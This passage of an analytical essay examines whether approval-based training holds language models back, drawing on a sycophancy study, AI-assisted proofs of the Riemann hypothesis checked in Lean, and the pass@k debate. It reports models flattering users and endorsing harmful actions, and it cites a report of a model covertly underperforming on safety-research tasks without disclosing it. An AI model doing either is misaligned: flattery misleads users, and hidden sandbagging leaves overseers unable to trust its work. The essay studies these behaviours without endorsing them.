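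People nevertheless rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9–15% higher. They also trusted the source more, and in the real-conflict experiment they rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher.

In that experiment, the agreeable model scored 0.46 points higher than the critical one for quality on a seven-point scale. If the ratings follow bell curves, the published margin of error implies that a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable model would be higher than one of the critical model about 59% of the time. This preference is small, but under the idealised formula for RLHF it can take a model from giving two answers equally often to almost always giving the preferred one.

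The result is good evidence that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship. But the alternative was a harsh model that, in the real conflicts, blamed people whatever they had done, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous situations. Some participants may have disliked the critical model because it was wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer flattery to a balanced reply that is kind about their motives and frank about their mistake. That comparison matters more for training, because developers want to know whether honest answers can also win approval.

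Why people approved is also unclear. Some participants called the flattering model fair or objective. In the preprint, about 7% of those who talked to it mentioned its objectivity without being asked, compared with 8% for the critical model. If people mistake agreement for an independent opinion, the cause is a failure of recognition. If they would still prefer the flattering model after learning of its bias, the cause is displacement. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might change once people can see the sycophancy, but they did not test this.

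### Signs of improvement

The *Science* paper appeared in March 2026, but the researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and some were already old by then. Newer models may behave differently. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies on its own targeted tests had fallen by more than half compared with GPT-4o.

Cheng and colleagues' data partly confirm this improvement. GPT-4o explicitly endorsed 15% of the harmful statements, and GPT-5 endorsed 4%. But GPT-5 also objected to fewer of them, 3% compared with 7%, so the change was mainly that it took sides less often. On the advice requests, GPT-5 endorsed users' actions more often than GPT-4o did. When the researchers had both models continue the conversations from the real-conflict experiment, each endorsed people's actions at a rate close to that of the deliberately sycophantic model.

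These results need not conflict, because OpenAI can train against replies its own tests identify as sycophantic, while a reply that calmly approves of a selfish decision may pass those tests. A company's test is most convincing when it compares the model's answers with those of informed people who have no reason to please the user, and includes cases in which the user is right. Without such cases, a model could improve its score by criticising everyone.

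When the models took a clear position on a harmful action, DeepSeek's endorsed it 71% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude, 25% for Gemini and 22% for Qwen. All of these were commercial or widely used assistants, so a popular assistant doesn't have to endorse harmful actions as often as DeepSeek's did. The data can't show which training choices made the difference.

### Refusals and corrections

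Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. This does not describe everything assistants do, because they sometimes contradict users who would prefer agreement. Even in Cheng and colleagues' tests, the models told users they were in the wrong in about half of the Reddit disputes and opposed slightly more than half of the harmful actions on which they took a clear position.

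One user described a plan to keep someone waiting for a video call without explanation. Gemini replied that this sounded passive-aggressive and was likely to damage the relationship. Given the same message, GPT-5 approved of the plan as a boundary and offered ways to word it.

Assistants also refuse some requests. Before each launch, OpenAI checks that a model meets its safety standards, mainly by testing how it responds to malicious users, and can block a release based on the results. Malicious users would prefer a model that complied, but the company chooses to reward refusal instead.

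The claim that assistants are designed to please is informative only if it means pleasing the people who read their answers, and refusals and corrections are evidence against that version. A defender could reply that a model that refuses is pleasing its developer instead of its user, but this changes the meaning of the claim. If "pleasing" covers every behaviour that training rewards, then a chess program pleases its programmers by winning, and the word no longer distinguishes flattery from competence.

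OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* is hard to reconcile with even the broader version of the claim. In it, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as research to make models more capable. The model did not disclose that its work on the safety tasks was worse.

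## What models have discovered when answers could be checked

Mathematics tests the critics' claim more directly than an assistant's manners can, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone likes it. During 2026, language models produced hundreds of new mathematical results. The most famous is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

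### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, every complex number at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. If that is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from its expected value by much more than √x. Mathematicians had believed this for decades, and thousands of published results depend on it, but nobody could prove it.

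Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement about curves over finite fields. The method counts points using a polynomial that vanishes with multiplicity, meaning several times over, at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it vanishes five times at each point in a set, that set has at most 20 points.

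Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

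Alpöge chose the direction of the work. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and steering the project to the right analogous problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article that describes months of repeated work under expert guidance. Nobody ran the same model without that guidance, so it is hard to judge how much the guidance mattered.

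Claude had failed at the problem a few months earlier. According to Anthropic, Claude was asked to prove the hypothesis and instead produced a smaller result about the zeta function. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the result, and two of the company's mathematicians did.

#### Seventeen million lines

A prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released only code in Lean. In this language, people or models write out each step of a proof so that a small program, the kernel, can check it against fixed logical rules. Maier puts the archive at about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

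Lean checks the proof of whatever statement the code contains, which may not be the statement mathematicians care about. For example, a file could redefine "zero" and prove something trivial. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore reports checks of both the statement and the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof, including two with a formal guarantee, based on set theory, that they accept only valid proofs. The communities certified the result a day after its release.

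Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the code also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which determine how primes are distributed in arithmetic progressions. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The shorter proof passed the same kinds of check.

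People have been slower to understand the proof. Three days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three companies' models, had reached 265 pages in its second version. The guide still relies on thirteen intermediate hypotheses that it does not prove.

The Lean check matters for the recognition limit because raters could not have told the original proof from a copy in which one of the 819,000 lemmas was false, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the copy. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

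The result is weaker evidence that a model can overturn what people believe, because almost everyone expected the hypothesis to be true. The same day saw the release of a similar case, a proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, made with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time without an outside force. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof's general strategy follows one of the paths mathematicians had expected to work.

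### From single prompts to a three-day run

Six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems.

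People contributed far less to each result than Alpöge did to his. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Staff still assembled the problems and decided what to publish. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study advised on the release.

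The checking was uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote in his November post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

A successful Lean check may not cover the proof in the accompanying paper. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof and the written proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations do not correspond. The theorem holds because Lean checked a proof of it, but Lean never checked the different argument in the paper.

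The mathematician Sophie Huiberts doubts that the October release was much of an advance. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), she argues that experts would soon have found similar results with or without language models, and that ChatGPT users had already found some of them. If she is right, many of the manuscripts brought discoveries forward by only a few months. But at least one did more than that by contributing to later work. According to Mowshowitz, the timeline of the Riemann proof begins with a determinant from OpenAI's release, so another researcher had built on the result within weeks. Such use is closer to a grounded measure of a result's value than anyone's first impression of the manuscript.

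In the third case, human involvement fell between a single prompt and months of guidance. In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used a research system running a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials that take many yes-or-no inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. If the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it. This implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

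Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis supplied the conjecture, and the start-up's staff built the research system. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it. Specialists with enough time could therefore have rewarded this proof on its merits, which is not yet true of the Riemann proof.

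### What the successes rule out

All of these systems started as networks trained to predict text, so their results refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people already know. The results leave open whether approval rewards, used alone, would hold a model back. Silver and Sutton expected agents to surpass human knowledge once their rewards stopped depending on human prejudgement, and a proof checker provides a reward that doesn't depend on it.

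Nobody outside the companies knows what mixture of rewards these models received, and several have never been released. Anthropic uses human preference selection in training its public models. If the internal models had similar training, approval did not prevent major discoveries when it was one signal among several. It may still have made those discoveries harder, or it may have made them easier by teaching the model to follow a mathematician's instructions over weeks of work. Separating these effects would require a comparison with a copy of the same model trained without the approval reward, and no company has published one.

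A checker can also help a model that wasn't trained with it. If a model gets each lemma right 99.9% of the time, with independent mistakes, the chance that it gets all 819,000 lemmas in the Riemann archive right on the first try is about 1 in 10³⁵⁶. If a program checks each lemma and the model retries the failures, it needs only about 820 extra attempts. Real proofs are harder than this, because a true lemma may be useless and a whole approach may fail. But a model trained only on approval could still benefit from the checker if it sometimes wrote the right lemma. We therefore can't tell from a finished proof which reward was used to train the model to find it.

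### New abilities or better odds

Controlled experiments on checkable rewards are more informative about training, though they use much smaller models and easier problems. Researchers disagree about whether such rewards teach a model anything new or only make it more reliable at what it could already do. The disagreement turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

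pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random choice of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers among 100, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%.

Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%. Training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%, because the model now rarely tries the approach that the second problem needs. The average over both problems is:

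| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 61% |

A user who asks once should choose the trained model. A researcher who can check 256 answers should choose the base model.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing base models with versions trained on checkable rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ones.

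The measure can count lucky guesses as successes when a problem requires only a final answer. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' successful answers to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most of them, so luck can't explain the whole pattern.

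Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counting an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. Another language model checked the reasoning. Under this rule, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems, even with many attempts. The result depends on the model that did the checking, which can also make mistakes about reasoning. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a correct Lean proof is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

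Longer training gave a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a more recent copy, so the model could move further from its starting point. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. On some mathematics tests, though, long training left pass@k at high k unchanged or lower. The starting model had also learned from a stronger model's worked answers, so it was not strictly a base model.

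The Olmo 3 results from 2026 fit either account. The finished models solved more mathematics problems in 16 attempts than their base model. But they had imitated worked reasoning before training on checkable rewards, and most of the models that skipped imitation improved little.

On long tasks, there is much less difference between gaining a new ability and improving the odds of success. In the example with 819,000 lemmas, raising the model's reliability from 99.9% to 99.9999% per lemma raises the chance of a complete proof without retries from 1 in 10³⁵⁶ to about 44%. Yue and colleagues could fairly call this a change in odds, since the less reliable model could write each lemma, but no one could ever have drawn enough samples to get the whole proof from it.

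The dispute also applies to training on approval, because the formula for the optimum is the same whether a person or a program supplies the reward. If training mostly makes a model's existing answers more frequent, both kinds of reward share that limit. But a checker favors correct answers even when raters would miss their merit.

#### A record search with an old technique

A model whose answers can be scored exactly will not necessarily find a new method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent families of solutions in fractions. Anyone can prove that a curve's rank is at least a given number by listing that many solutions and having a computer confirm that they are independent. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32.

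The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta's report *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The new curves are useful contributions because they satisfy an independent test and nobody had them before. But the people and models extended a known method instead of replacing it, and whether ranks have an upper limit is still unknown.

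A rater's taste has no influence on whether a curve has rank 32, yet the search still relied on a technique from 2006. Critics of approval training might see this as the conservatism they predict, but reliance on familiar methods must have other causes, such as the difficulty of finding a better one. This is a single case, and the Riemann proof is evidence to the contrary.

### Work that no program can check

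Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities in general to keep improving quickly. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said after the Riemann proof that its methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

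Evidence for a gap is easier to find than evidence that it is growing. In METR's study, coding agents passed automatic tests with work that the projects' human reviewers would not have accepted as it stood. Reviewers rated Claude's research ideas highly as proposals, but the ideas lost their lead once researchers tried them. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and each measured the gap only once. To show that it is growing, researchers would have to repeat such a study with newer models, using scales on which a given gain represents the same improvement for both kinds of work.

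The October manuscripts offer a more recent comparison, because the same documents contain both kinds of work. A proof is either correct or incorrect, while good exposition and fair credit to earlier authors are matters of judgement. Huiberts found the proofs "fiendishly hard to parse", criticised the attribution and objected to OpenAI spreading 372 results over hundreds of files. The prose version of the Riemann proof had similar faults. Alpöge recalled that its first theorem began by explaining that a number different from 1/2 must be either larger or smaller.

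A likely explanation for these faults is that training rewarded the models for correct proofs and gave too little weight to what readers need. A reward too close to human taste seems a less likely cause, because mathematicians can recognise unreadable writing in minutes and the manuscripts don't seem written to please. More human judgement in training might have made them more useful. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases, which suggests that it regards the faults as fixable.

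Forecasting is a less convincing example of a gap. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof like Alpöge's within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The same family of models was therefore much better at proving the theorem than at predicting the proof. But one missed forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's ability, and people did badly too. The typical forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, and Williams reports that Tao had suggested 2050.

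#### Evidence against a chasm

Models have also improved at some open-ended work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil said several people had written to report problems they had found with the help of AI models. Lean cannot find gaps in a prose argument, though other mathematicians can confirm a gap once someone points it out. A system that only told people what they wanted to hear would not point out such gaps.

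Good exposition is also possible. Tao describes another proof from the same day, about the related Euler equations, as human-readable. Its three human authors wrote it with heavy AI assistance, and it is unknown how much of the clarity came from them. In fiction, trained writers came to favor models' imitations of an author once the models had trained on that author's books. The improvement came from better examples, without any checker for style.

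#### Explanations other than approval

That last result suggests that scarce data explains part of the gap. A developer can check millions of proofs and programs automatically, but getting a trustworthy verdict on a research idea requires carrying it out. Each project in the study by Si and colleagues cost about $2,600, so testing 10,000 ideas once each would cost about $26 million before computing. Reinforcement learning also needs several answers to each prompt, so with four ideas per prompt, that money would cover only 2,500 prompts. Even a developer with no interest in pleasing anyone would face this shortage of trustworthy verdicts. Developers fall back on quick human judgements, or on rubrics that a model applies, because these are cheap enough to collect in quantity.

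Unreliable evaluation can also make progress on open-ended work look slower than it is. Suppose a model's work was better than a human expert's in 50% of comparisons last year and in 90% this year. If evaluators pick the better work only 60% of the time, the model's measured win rate rises from 50% to 58%. A gain of 40 points is then measured as 8, whereas a proof checker would have shown all 40. Evaluators can also overestimate work, as reviewers did with research proposals they could not test.

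These explanations overlap with the critics' argument, since developers depend on approval because verdicts are scarce and unreliable. But they imply different remedies. If raters' taste is the main obstacle, adding more of their judgements to training should leave the gap unchanged. If the obstacle is the shortage of good verdicts, adding careful judgements from specialists who have had time to work through the output should narrow it. Mathematical writing would be a good place to test this, because Lean can confirm that the proofs stay correct while readers judge whether the papers improve.
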